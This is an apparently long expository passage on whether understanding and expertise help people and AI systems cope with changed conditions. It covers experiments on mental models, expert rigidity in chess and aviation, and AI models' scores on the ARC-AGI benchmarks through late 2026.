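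The table shows the average number of shots the boys needed before they could hit the target three times in a row.

| Group | Six inches deep | Two inches deep |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9.1 | 6.0 |
| A: refraction | 8.5 | 5.4 |
| B: refraction and the effect of depth | 7.7 | 4.6 |

The explanation helped a little, and the extra sentence helped a little more, but the differences were small compared with the variation between boys. Of the six comparisons between two groups at the same depth, only one would pass the usual modern test of statistical significance, the two-inch comparison between group B and the boys who got no explanation.

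The replication also differs from Judd's account in that the explanation helped as much with learning the original task as with adapting to the new one. Group B's lead over the boys without an explanation was 1.4 shots both before and after the change. The boys without an explanation also coped quite well with the new depth, needing a third fewer shots than before. Many boys in every group suddenly worked out where to aim, with remarks such as "I see the catch", so some of those who had read nothing about refraction may have had a rough model of their own by the time the depth changed.

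### A control panel from Star Trek

A clearer advantage appeared when the explanation told people what each control did. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, asked 40 people to make a light flash on a panel of switches, buttons and indicator lights. Half of them first learned that the panel fired the starship Enterprise's energy weapons, called phasers. The ship sent power through a booster to two accumulators, which stored it, and the operator chose which accumulator supplied the phasers. This group had to pass a quiz on the system before continuing. The other half got no explanation of how the device worked inside.

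Both groups then practised the same ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. The group with the explanation took an average of 194 seconds to learn each procedure, compared with 270 for the other group. But it had already spent 19 minutes on the explanation, about six minutes more than it saved during practice, so learning by rote was quicker overall for someone who needed only these ten procedures.

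The group given the explanation also did better a week later, carrying out 78 percent of procedures correctly, compared with 71 percent for the rote group. When there were pointless steps to skip, it skipped them 48 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the rote group. For example, if the booster's light stayed off, nothing further down the line could work, so the operator could report a fault at once instead of trying to fire first.

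Both groups had practised all of these malfunctions, so the experiment provides little evidence about new ones. In a second experiment, Kieras and Bovair gave ten other people no procedures. Only five learned the phaser story, but all ten had to work out for themselves how to operate the panel and what to do when something failed. The table shows the average number of switch movements and button presses they needed for each malfunction.

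| | With the explanation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| First round of malfunctions | 9.2 | 23.1 |
| Second round | 8.4 | 10.7 |
| Third round | – | 8.2 |

The people without an explanation worked mostly by trial and error. In the first round, fewer than half of their button presses could have had any effect. For the rest, the power was off, for example, or the button belonged to the other accumulator. In the group with an explanation, 85 percent of presses were appropriate. But after two rounds of practice, both groups handled the malfunctions equally efficiently. The explanation helped most the first time something went wrong, so it matters most for faults that happen only once. With five people in each group, the size of the advantage is uncertain, though the difference was too large to put down to chance.

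Phasers don't exist, so the story can't have helped by teaching anyone real physics. Kieras and Bovair argue that an explanation helps only if people can use it to work out what to do, and that it can be quite superficial. In a follow-up report, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras concludes that neither the overall purpose of a system nor the general principles behind it are important for working that out. The operators needed to know which part fed which other part, and which switch controlled the flow between them.

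Even with this knowledge, people didn't always draw the right conclusion. In one malfunction in the first experiment, the main accumulator's light was on but the phasers did not fire, so the phasers had to be broken. Switching to the second accumulator couldn't help, but 80 percent of the group with the explanation tried it, compared with 90 percent of the rote group. The explanation also seems to have led some people to conclude wrongly that the device could not work, and so not to press the firing button. This mistake accounted for 28 percent of the errors in the group with the explanation and 5 percent in the rote group.

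Part of the benefit after a week may have come from memory, since someone who knows how the device works can reconstruct a forgotten step. Between 2005 and 2007, Nicole Woods, Lee Brooks and Geoffrey Norman reported a similar effect in medical diagnosis. Students who had learned how diseases cause their symptoms did about as well at first as students who had learned the symptoms as lists, but they did better after a delay. This is a good reason to teach causes, but the diseases stayed the same during the delay, so the results don't show that the students would cope with a disease that had begun to behave differently.

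### When principles made no difference

One would expect explanations to be most useful to operators of factories and power stations, since their equipment can fail in ways that no manual covers. Morris and Rouse (1985), in *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving*, tested this with PLANT, a simulation in which the operator controls the flow of fluid through a network of tanks and valves. One group received only basic instructions. A second also learned procedures for running the plant, a third learned the basics and the principles of how the plant's parts affect each other over time, and a fourth learned all three. All four groups then had to keep up production while diagnosing familiar and unfamiliar failures.

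A written test showed that the groups had learned different things, but their production was equal and they diagnosed the unfamiliar failures equally well. The groups with procedures kept the plant steadier. This doesn't show that procedures are better than principles in unfamiliar conditions, because neither helped there. The lack of a difference is also weaker evidence than a clear difference would have been, since an experiment can miss an effect if it has too few participants, or if the faults are so easy or so hard that knowledge makes little difference.

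But other studies support the result. *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris's 1985 review of research on mental models, lists five studies of process control, including their own, in which teaching theory did not improve performance and sometimes made it worse. Studies of electronics technicians gave similar results. In one, technicians knew less theory three years after their training than straight after it, but were better at finding faults. In mathematics, students who had learned general principles were better at answering questions about the subject, while those who had learned methods of calculation were better at solving problems.

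Most of these findings concern ordinary performance, and the earlier sections give no reason to expect that it requires understanding. PLANT is the more serious challenge because it included unfamiliar faults. Rouse and Morris think the principles were relevant but people needed help applying them. They cite experiments with word puzzles and mathematical problems in which people benefited from a clue or an analogy only after someone told them it applied. In *Human Problem Solving in Process Control*, a dissertation on the same task, Morris (1983) likewise recommends using theory sparingly in training and helping operators use what they already know.

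When nobody has foreseen a problem, nobody can tell people which principle to apply to it. Rouse and Morris acknowledge this, and add that nobody can write a reliable procedure for it either. They suggest training people on several different systems, some of them unfamiliar, so that they have to fall back on general principles. They cite one study in which training in several contexts improved problem-solving in new ones. Twenty years later, in *Learning to Troubleshoot*, Jonassen and Hung (2006) still judged that neither traditional approach, teaching theory or teaching specific procedures, had given learners fault-finding skills they could transfer.

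Teaching people a theory also may not give them a model they will use. Several studies in the review found that students who had taken college physics still believed that a moving object must have a force pushing it. Everyday life rarely contradicts this belief, so the students could keep it alongside Newton's laws and pass their exams. In an unusual situation, they may then rely on the old belief, which a test of theoretical knowledge would not have revealed.

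### A wheel that improved without being understood

People who don't understand how something works might still find good solutions by copying what works, making small changes and keeping the improvements. In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide in or out. Two things determine its speed. A wheel with its weights near the hub is easier to set spinning, and a wheel that is heavier on the upper, downhill side gets a better start.

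Seventy French students took part in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and the next student in the chain saw the settings and speeds of the last two attempts. The average speed on the final attempt rose from 124 metres an hour for the first student in each chain to 146 for the fifth. The maximum possible speed was about 154, so the chains achieved roughly 70 percent of the improvement still possible after the first student.

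After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. Their average score did not improve along the chain, and was 4.6 for the first students and 4.5 for the last. This is not very surprising, because every student was new to the wheel and had received only two settings, without anything their predecessor had learned about why those settings worked.

Derex and colleagues therefore ran another 14 chains in which students could also pass on a written theory. The wheels improved at about the same rate as before, and understanding changed little, although the last students in these chains did slightly better on the test. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both things that matter, the distance of the weights from the hub and the wheel's balance. Fifteen received a theory about distance alone, 17 received one about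 balance alone, and 18 received an irrelevant one.

Students with half of the correct theory understood that half better than students with no theory did, but understood the other half worse. Their experiments probably explain this. Those who believed that the weights should be close to the hub mostly built balanced wheels, so they never saw what an unbalanced one could do. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Derex said that such people "get stuck with a partially correct solution". This matters more for robustness than the flat test scores do, because a true explanation can leave people less prepared for a change in something it leaves out.

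Derex and colleagues presented the experiment as support for the view that technologies such as bows and kayaks developed mainly because people kept small improvements over many generations, without having to understand them. The biologist Kevin Laland agreed, telling Scientific American that people rarely understand why the practices they adopt work. Olivier Morin, of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, objected that the students had some understanding, though imperfect, and did not tinker at random. The data support him, since the students' wheels were usually either balanced or heavier on the side that gives a better start, and students without a theory scored above chance on the test. Derex and colleagues accept that intelligence plays some part, so the two sides mostly disagree about how much.

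Other researchers have repeated the experiment to find out. François Osiurak's group in Lyon concluded that people also rely on technical reasoning, the ability to think without words about how objects behave and apply this in new situations. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, by Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues, contrasts this with theories in which people mostly copy blindly and keep whatever works. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, a study of basket-making, also points to causal reasoning, because participants who had never made a basket could plan and build one. It adds that people are much less likely to work out how an object was made when its construction is hard to see.

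Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg, reported in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. The results followed the same general trends as the two earlier versions. They argue that the experiment shows what people did but not how they thought, so the rising speeds fit both the copying and the reasoning accounts. In all three versions, people often did worse on their first attempt than the person before them, apparently because they began by trying their own ideas instead of copying blindly.

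Neither Derex and colleagues nor Högberg and colleagues changed the wheel or the track and then let the participants adapt. The final test in Gothenburg asked which wheel would be faster in the experiment the participants had just done. Because the task stayed the same, selecting whatever scored best, much as training does for a neural network, was enough to come close to the maximum.

A small change would turn the experiment into a test of robustness. Suppose the researchers turned the wheel by half a rotation before releasing it. If the wheel had been fast because its upper side was heavy, that side would now be at the bottom, and the wheel might start slowly or not at all. Someone who knew why the old setting worked could swap the weights on opposite spokes and recover the speed at the first attempt. A person who had only inherited the setting would have to search again, although with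 a wheel this simple that might take only a few attempts.

### When an explanation helps

The explanations that worked best described how the thing that later changed affected the result. The phaser story did this for every part that could fail, and Group B's extra sentence did it for the depth of the water. General theory often doesn't, since an operator can know the laws of thermodynamics without knowing which valve has stuck. But this can't be the whole difference, because the principles taught for PLANT described how that system's parts affect each other and still didn't help.

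Practice in using the explanation may account for some of the rest. The people who learned about the phasers had to answer questions such as what would happen if they pressed a certain button, and those in the second experiment had a diagram of the system in front of them throughout. The PLANT operators could show on paper that they had learned the principles, but that is different from having used them to find a fault. Practice isn't always necessary, however. The boys with the air gun, whose only unknown was where to aim, seem to have gained something from just reading a page about refraction.

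The tasks also left different amounts of time for reasoning. Nothing changed while a boy thought about his next shot or an operator thought about what to do at the phaser panel. PLANT kept running, and its operators had to maintain production while they looked for the fault. This is closer to what a pilot faces when instruments suddenly disagree. Working from a model takes time and attention, so someone with neither to spare may do no better than someone without a model. This fits the results, but none of these experiments tested the same people on the same problem with and without time pressure. They also differed in so many other ways that comparing them can't show how much each factor matters.

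The phaser panel would be a good way to test this. Researchers could teach the explanation to half of the participants, give half of each group a time limit, and then introduce two kinds of fault. The first would be a broken part, which the explanation covers. For the second, they would secretly rewire the panel so that each firing button drew on the opposite accumulator, which would make the explanation wrong. People who trusted the explanation might then take longer to find the new combination than people who had not been taught it and simply tried every button.

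## Does expertise make people flexible or rigid?

Most of the people in those experiments were beginners who had practised for no more than a few hours. Experts have practised for years, which might give them enough knowledge to handle almost anything in their field, or might fix their habits so firmly that a small change disrupts their performance.

### Greenhouses and fields

In *Two Courses of Expertise* (1984), the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki argued that practice can make people either flexible or rigid. A routine expert performs a skill quickly, accurately and almost automatically, but can't adapt it to new problems. An adaptive expert also understands the skill. Hatano and Inagaki meant that such an expert can explain why the skill works, or can at least judge which variations would work and adjust it when conditions change.

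Their example of a routine expert is an amateur gardener who grows flowers by following instructions, in a greenhouse that automatically controls temperature and humidity. An experienced farmer, by contrast, has watched crops grow in good and bad years, and can probably deal with strange weather or a plant disease. Routine experts can still be very skilled. Hatano's studies found that abacus masters could calculate without an abacus by picturing one, and could repeat 15 digits forwards or backwards. They could remember only about seven letters or fruit names, like anyone else.

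Hatano and Inagaki suggested three conditions that favour adaptive expertise. The work should vary naturally, as farming does, so that the usual method sometimes fails and people see what happens when they change it. Not much should depend on the result, because someone working for a reward tends to stick with the safe method. And the people around the learner should care about why a method works, not just how fast the work gets done. They called these ideas speculations, since there was little evidence at the time. The second condition is hard to meet for pilots and surgeons, whose mistakes can kill people, though they can experiment safely in a simulator.

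Saying that adaptive experts adapt well is circular if the ability to adapt is part of what defines them. A more useful claim is that experts who can explain their skill, or who learned it under varied conditions, will cope better with a change they haven't met before.

Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, starts from the common finding that people become less flexible as they gain expertise. He attributes this to cognitive entrenchment, in which the mental frameworks people use in their field become very stable. But he argues that entrenchment also depends on the task environment and on where people direct their attention, so experts can avoid it. His view is close to Hatano and Inagaki's, and both need experiments to support them.

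### Chess positions and bridge rules

Chess players' memory is the classic example of a skill closely fitted to its usual conditions. After seeing a position from a real game for a few seconds, a master can recall where far more of the pieces were than a weaker player can. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon found that this advantage almost disappeared when they arranged the pieces at random. Fernand Gobet and Simon showed in 1996 that a small advantage remains, perhaps because even a random position contains a few familiar patterns by chance.

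Chase and Simon estimated that a master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns. Players seem to remember many of these patterns as belonging to particular squares, since they recall a position less well when an experimenter shifts part of it across the board or mirrors it. The Othello network's local rules were similarly tied to particular squares. But the chess experiments test memory, and a master doesn't need to memorise random positions to play well.

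In 1989, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had experts and novices play altered versions of the card game bridge against a computer. According to *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008), changes to the way the game looked caused more trouble for novices, while changes to its deeper structure caused more trouble for experts. Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, describes one version that changed the bidding, in which players compete to set the terms for the hand.

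Yet the experts still played the altered game better than the novices, so whether they were less robust depends on the measure, as it did with the Atari agents. A hypothetical expert whose score drops from 90 to 70 has lost more than a novice whose score drops from 50 to 45, but still plays better. In another study that Wiley describes, the experts did worse than the novices. Expert accountants and novices read about a new tax rule that disallowed some standard business deductions, and the experts were less likely to apply it correctly.

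Bilalić and colleagues object that such studies don't test experts in their own field, because bridge with new rules is a new game in which nobody is an expert yet. This is a reasonable objection, since expertise shouldn't be expected to carry over very far. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, call the lack of transfer to other fields one of the main findings of research on experts. For example, they say that skill at escaping checkmate is unrelated to skill at detecting fraud. But accountants still have to do their work after a tax law changes, so a change of rules is a fair test of robustness, even if a poor result doesn't show that experts are rigid in the work they trained for.

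### A good move that hides a better one

Bilalić and colleagues measured rigidity within a field by adapting a 1942 experiment in which Abraham Luchins had people solve puzzles about measuring water with jugs. The first five puzzles needed the same long method. More than 80 percent of people then kept using it on puzzles that also had a much shorter solution. When only the short method worked, 64 percent failed to find it, compared with 5 percent of people who had not learned the long one. Psychologists call this tendency to stick with a learned method the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

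Chess players already have habits, so the researchers didn't need to teach them any. The first problem could be won in five moves with the smothered mate, a famous trick that every young player learns, or in three with a less familiar solution. The researchers asked players to find the shortest win while thinking aloud. In a second experiment, other experts looked for the best move in four positions that each had a tempting but inferior one. Weaker players received versions in which a small change had disabled the familiar solution. The table shows how many players found the better solution.

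| Players | Familiar solution | First problem | Four other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | Available | 100% | 92% (with international masters) |
| International masters | Available | 50% | 92% (with grandmasters) |
| Masters | Available | 18% | 69% |
| Candidate masters | Available | 0% | 35% |
| Class A | Disabled | 63% | 91% |
| Class B | Disabled | 13% | 66% |
| Class C, average players | Disabled | 0% | 47% |

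The familiar solution thus reduced candidate masters to about the level of average players, whom they would normally beat every time. They had the knowledge to find the better solution, since every expert who missed it found it once the familiar one no longer worked.

In the first problem, every expert saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter, so those who missed the shorter win weren't being lazy. Grandmasters typically found it after seven seconds, and the players who missed it gave up after eight or nine. Twelve other experts guessed that 74 percent of masters and 59 percent of candidate masters would find it. So people who know a field well can be poor judges of where their colleagues will go wrong, which is a problem if they design the tests.

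A player who misses a quicker win still wins. But in one of the four other positions, the familiar move lets the opponent force a win, and only 13 percent of the candidate masters found the right move.

The third experiment comes closest to testing whether players understood their own rules. Bilalić and colleagues recruited 12 specialists in a particular opening and showed them three positions. In the first, the standard plan of advancing a certain pawn was correct. In the second, a white bishop stood on a different square, which specialists know makes the plan bad. All 12 solved both. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but a white knight had also moved and could no longer reach the square from which it would have spoiled the plan, so the pawn advance was correct again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and none of the other seven players did.

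Most of the seven considered the advance and rejected it. They seem to have used a shortcut, treating the bishop's position as a reason in itself, although it mattered only in combination with the knight's. The successful players were dissatisfied with the other plans, went back to the advance they had rejected, and worked out what the knight's move had changed.

Across all three experiments, more skilled players were more flexible, and Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the way to avoid rigidity is "not less expertise but more". They explain this mainly by the best players having stored more patterns and distinguishing them more finely. On that account, a grandmaster would be something like a route driver who knows a great many detours. The third experiment fits this explanation less well, because the players had to calculate. But even that experiment used the ordinary rules of chess,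 so the results can't show whether grandmasters would also adapt best to new rules.

The experts' mistakes resemble those of the chess network that rejected winning sacrifices, because in both cases a habit overrode knowledge that was already there.

### Emergencies that don't follow the drill

Airline pilots practise emergencies repeatedly, often in predictable drills. Stephen Casner of NASA and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested how well these drills prepare them. In a realistic simulator, they gave 18 working Boeing 747 pilots emergencies in the form they knew from training, and all 18 responded correctly. When the same emergencies came up in ways that differed from the usual drill, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015).

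The emergencies were a sudden change in wind near the ground, an engine failure on take-off, and a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* also reports that pilots took longer to respond when the event surprised them.

The pilots had trained for every one of the emergencies, and only the presentation was new. A perfect score in the drill therefore didn't guarantee a good response to the same fault on another day. The same problem has occurred in real flight. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees performance and stress responses* recounts that when Colgan Air Flight 3407 stalled near Buffalo in 2009, the crew pulled the control column back and overrode the automatic safety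 system. The plane crashed, killing everyone on board. Pilots learn early in their training that the right response to a stall is to lower the nose.

The review suggests that surprise, or the physical reaction of being startled, may explain the pilots' errors in the simulator. Geven instead emphasised that pilots in drills know which emergency is coming, so they never practise recognising it.

Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, tested whether less predictable training would help. Twenty airline pilots each spent about half an hour practising with a simulated light aircraft, a type most of them hadn't flown much. All practised handling the same two faults, a failed engine and a failed rudder. One group knew in advance what would fail and practised each fault in a block. The other group knew only that something would go wrong. Their faults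 came in mixed order, and the wind and the timing and manner of each fault varied. After meeting a fault for the first time in a pair of runs, these pilots also learned what it was and how to respond.

In the main test, everyone took off from an unfamiliar airport. The right engine gradually lost more than half its thrust, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. With uneven thrust, an aircraft turns and rolls towards the weak engine. The pilot can hold it level with the control surfaces, but these need fast-moving air, and below about 80 knots they can't counteract full power from the good engine. A pilot therefore has to land fast, or use little power and come down steeply. Neither group had practised this landing.

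Nine of the ten pilots with varied training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Of the other eight in the predictable group, four landed off the runway and four lost control in the air. Three pilots in this group reacted to losing roll control by adding power, which made the roll worse. As they slowed to 80 knots at the end of the flight, pilots in the predictable group averaged 56 percent of full throttle on the good engine, compared with 19 percent in the varied group.

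Landman and colleagues think varied practice gave pilots a better grasp of how thrust, speed and the controls affect one another. Consistent with this, the varied group rated the faults as easier to understand. But those pilots had also experienced a wider range of speeds, winds and turbulence, so part of their advantage may come from having seen more cases. Training game programs on varied levels raised the same doubt.

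Just before the main test, all the pilots also faced a surprise unrelated to their practice, an airspeed indicator that read lower and lower after take-off. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify the problem and the predictable group 136, a difference that could easily be chance. Practice with surprises in general thus brought no clear benefit, whereas practice with the same physical principles in different forms did help. With only nine usable times in each group, however, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. They also tested everyone soon after practice, so nobody knows how long the advantage lasts.

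### When to trust a hunch

In an emergency there is often no time to reason, and an expert has to act on what feels right. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that such intuitions mislead people, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions served them well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) found that they mostly agreed. Both accept Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Something in the situation reminds the expert of a stored pattern, which supplies an answer.

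This works only if two conditions hold. The surroundings must be regular enough that observable signs are reliably connected to what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those connections through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions, and some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test did. Stock pickers don't, because any reliable public sign that a share will rise would already have raised its price.

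Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor seemed to be good at predicting which patients would get typhoid, but he was infecting them himself. He felt their tongues to check his hunches and didn't wash his hands between patients.

An unknown unknown can break both conditions at once. Signs may no longer mean what they used to, and nobody has had feedback on a situation that hasn't happened before. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding of the structural supports has been unexpectedly damaged. The fire obeys the same physics as any other, but the signs that normally show how long a building will stand may no longer be reliable, and few firefighters have fought enough such fires to learn better ones. Some of their hunches will still be right, but a hunch based on an unreliable sign feels just like a good one, and Kahneman and Klein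 stress that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

Experts sometimes recognize a situation but still check their plan before acting. When Klein and his colleagues interviewed fire crew commanders in the 1980s, they found that the commanders usually thought of a single plan, then imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. If it wouldn't, they changed it or tried another. This check uses a causal model, and it can show that a familiar plan doesn't suit an unfamiliar fire. But it can only reveal problems that the commander's model includes, so it too would miss damaged shielding that nobody knows about.

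### Noticing, slowing down and asking for help

So people overfit to their practice, much as game programs do. KataGo usually kept predicting a win until its ring of stones was nearly captured. The evidence is uneven for the common claim that human experts are better at noticing when something is wrong, slowing down, and asking for help.

Experts do notice some problems. All 20 of Landman's pilots reported afterwards that they had felt the aircraft becoming harder to control. But noticing this was not enough for eight of the ten with predictable training, who still failed to land on the runway. The chess experts had no sign of a problem, because the familiar move appeared to work. Kahneman and Klein count recognising an unusual situation as a mark of real expertise, but they support this with descriptions of doctors who realised that a case fitted no known category, not with an experiment.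 They also hedge the broader claim that true experts "know when they don't know" with the words "it is said".

Experts did slow down in the chess experiments. In the first, all the players kept looking after they had found a win, though only for a few seconds, and this didn't help most of those below grandmaster. In the third, the best players returned to a plan they had already dismissed. KataGo can also search for longer, but this didn't always prevent its rings of stones from being captured. A pilot whose aircraft is rolling has no time to stop and think.

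None of these experiments tested whether people ask for help or whether asking helps. Landman and colleagues left out air traffic control and checklists, and the chess players worked alone. Kahneman and Klein report, from Klein's experience of such professions, that weather forecasters and engineers tend to decline questions outside their competence and know who could answer them better. This is plausible, but it concerns questions that people can see are outside their field, and a problem may still look familiar after an unforeseen change.

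A designer could also let a program get help by having it hand over to a person whenever its confidence was low, as Dietterich's group tried to do by letting its insect classifier abstain. KataGo has no one to hand over to and no way to do it. Even if it had both, its confidence would have to fall at the right moments, which it did not. The person would also have to be paying attention, and Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

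## Can today's AI learn a game it has never seen?

The Atari agents, chess players and pilots described so far mostly faced altered versions of something they had practised. A harder test is a game the player has never seen, given without instructions. In March 2026, the strongest AI models scored under 1 percent on a benchmark of such games. By September, one of them scored almost perfectly, but only when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

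### Skill and the speed of learning it

The benchmark grew out of François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or by building in their own knowledge of the task. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. If two drivers move to a new city and end up knowing it equally well, the one who needed ten trips learned more efficiently than the one who needed a hundred.

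Developers can prepare a program for situations it has never encountered, so Chollet also considered whether a task is new to the developers. He used the term developer-aware generalisation for handling tasks that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. This is close to coping with an unknown unknown, except that the tester knows what the task is.

His first benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Language models did badly until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent after training on the public puzzles, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best scores fell to about 3 percent on a harder set of puzzles. By November 2026, OpenAI's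 GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8 percent on that set, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the benchmarks, doubts that these gains come only from models getting better at new puzzles. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved a puzzle given as a grid of numbers. In its reasoning, the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the benchmark's colour codes. The prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark, so the model had probably seen a lot of ARC puzzles in training. Developers can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles and train it on the solutions, after which few hidden puzzles would be unfamiliar to it.

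### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy and teaches the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new elements. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help.

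The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so the games require only basic notions such as objects, shapes, gravity and other creatures with goals. They also tried to make the games different from existing video games and from each other. They judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Outside the opening levels, random play should almost never succeed.

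Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps another 55 hidden to test companies' models and 55 more for its annual competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones, and the designers deliberately made them different.

The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that each game can be solved by some people, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games.

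The score rewards learning from few actions. For each level, the baseline h is the number of actions taken by the median player among those who finished it. An agent that finishes the level in a actions gets

(h/a)²,

and an unfinished level scores zero. The game's score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. Here is an example with five levels:

| Level | Baseline h | Agent's actions a | Level score | Weight |
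|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 4 |
| 5 | 60 | not finished | 0 | 5 |

The game's score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.64) / 15, or 37 percent, although the agent finished four of the five levels. An agent that beats the baseline on a level earns a small, capped bonus, but its score for the game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it finished, which is 10/15 here. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

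### From under 1 percent to 100

An agent that finished only the first level of every five-level game, at the baseline speed, would score 1/15, or 6.7 percent. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent, so it rarely finished even the easy opening levels at near human speed.

The next models did no better. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 records of play for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and found three common kinds of failure. Some models worked out what an action did in one place but not the general rule behind it. Others mistook the game for a familiar one that it resembled. Still others finished an early level without learning anything they could use in later ones.

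In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent. After the GPT-5.6 result, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* extrapolated the trend to a near-perfect score by the end of the year. A model reached that level in less than two months, but its score depended on the harness, the software that passes a model each new frame and carries out its moves. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own way of keeping the model's reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

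The table adds later models. Their figures come from ARC Prize and from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the competition results that the foundation released on 4 December.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

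Many smaller models still score close to zero, including some that are good at the older puzzles. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3. A model can evidently be good at finding a rule from examples and still be bad at choosing which actions to try, although part of the difference may come from the harness.

Entrants in the competition had to use much less computing power and had no internet access. Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 percent, and that nobody won the $700,000 grand prize. Tufa Labs had also won the 2025 trial competition, with 12.58 percent on three hidden games. It used a network that predicted which actions would change the picture and so explored less blindly.

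Near-perfect scores require efficient play. With OpenAI's settings, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games.

### Writing down the rules

Many of the successful systems write down rules for the game, test them against what happens and use them to plan. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, instructed a language model to do this with a computer program. The agent tries some actions and writes a program to predict the next frame. It then replays all its past moves in the program and corrects the rules until every predicted frame matches the real one exactly. It also simplifies the program by replacing special cases with general rules. Finally, it uses the program to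 search for a winning series of moves and plays them in the real game, stopping as soon as a frame differs from the prediction.

With GPT-5.5, this agent scored 58 percent on the public games. With the standard harness, the same model had scored 0.43 percent on the hidden games. Those games are harder, so the difference in harness can't explain the whole gap.

GPT-6 Astra did something similar without a harness designed for it. It kept notes in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a plan to change the lengths of two coloured mechanisms. In another test, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way around, then added one for fighting and one for the guards' patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what it saw.

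*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that tests each idea about the rules with a few actions. It records confirmed rules and rejected ideas in files, so it doesn't have to test them again when its earlier text no longer fits into the model's input. The entry ran on one graphics card and scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard.

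Working this way comes close to understanding, defined as having a model that correctly predicts what would happen if something changed. Each action is a small intervention whose expected result follows from the written rules. Later levels provide the stronger evidence because they rearrange the game's elements, so an agent that plays them efficiently must have made mostly correct predictions about situations it had not seen. GPT-5.5 typically fails because it knows what a key does in the current arrangement but not why, and this partial knowledge becomes unreliable when the arrangement changes.

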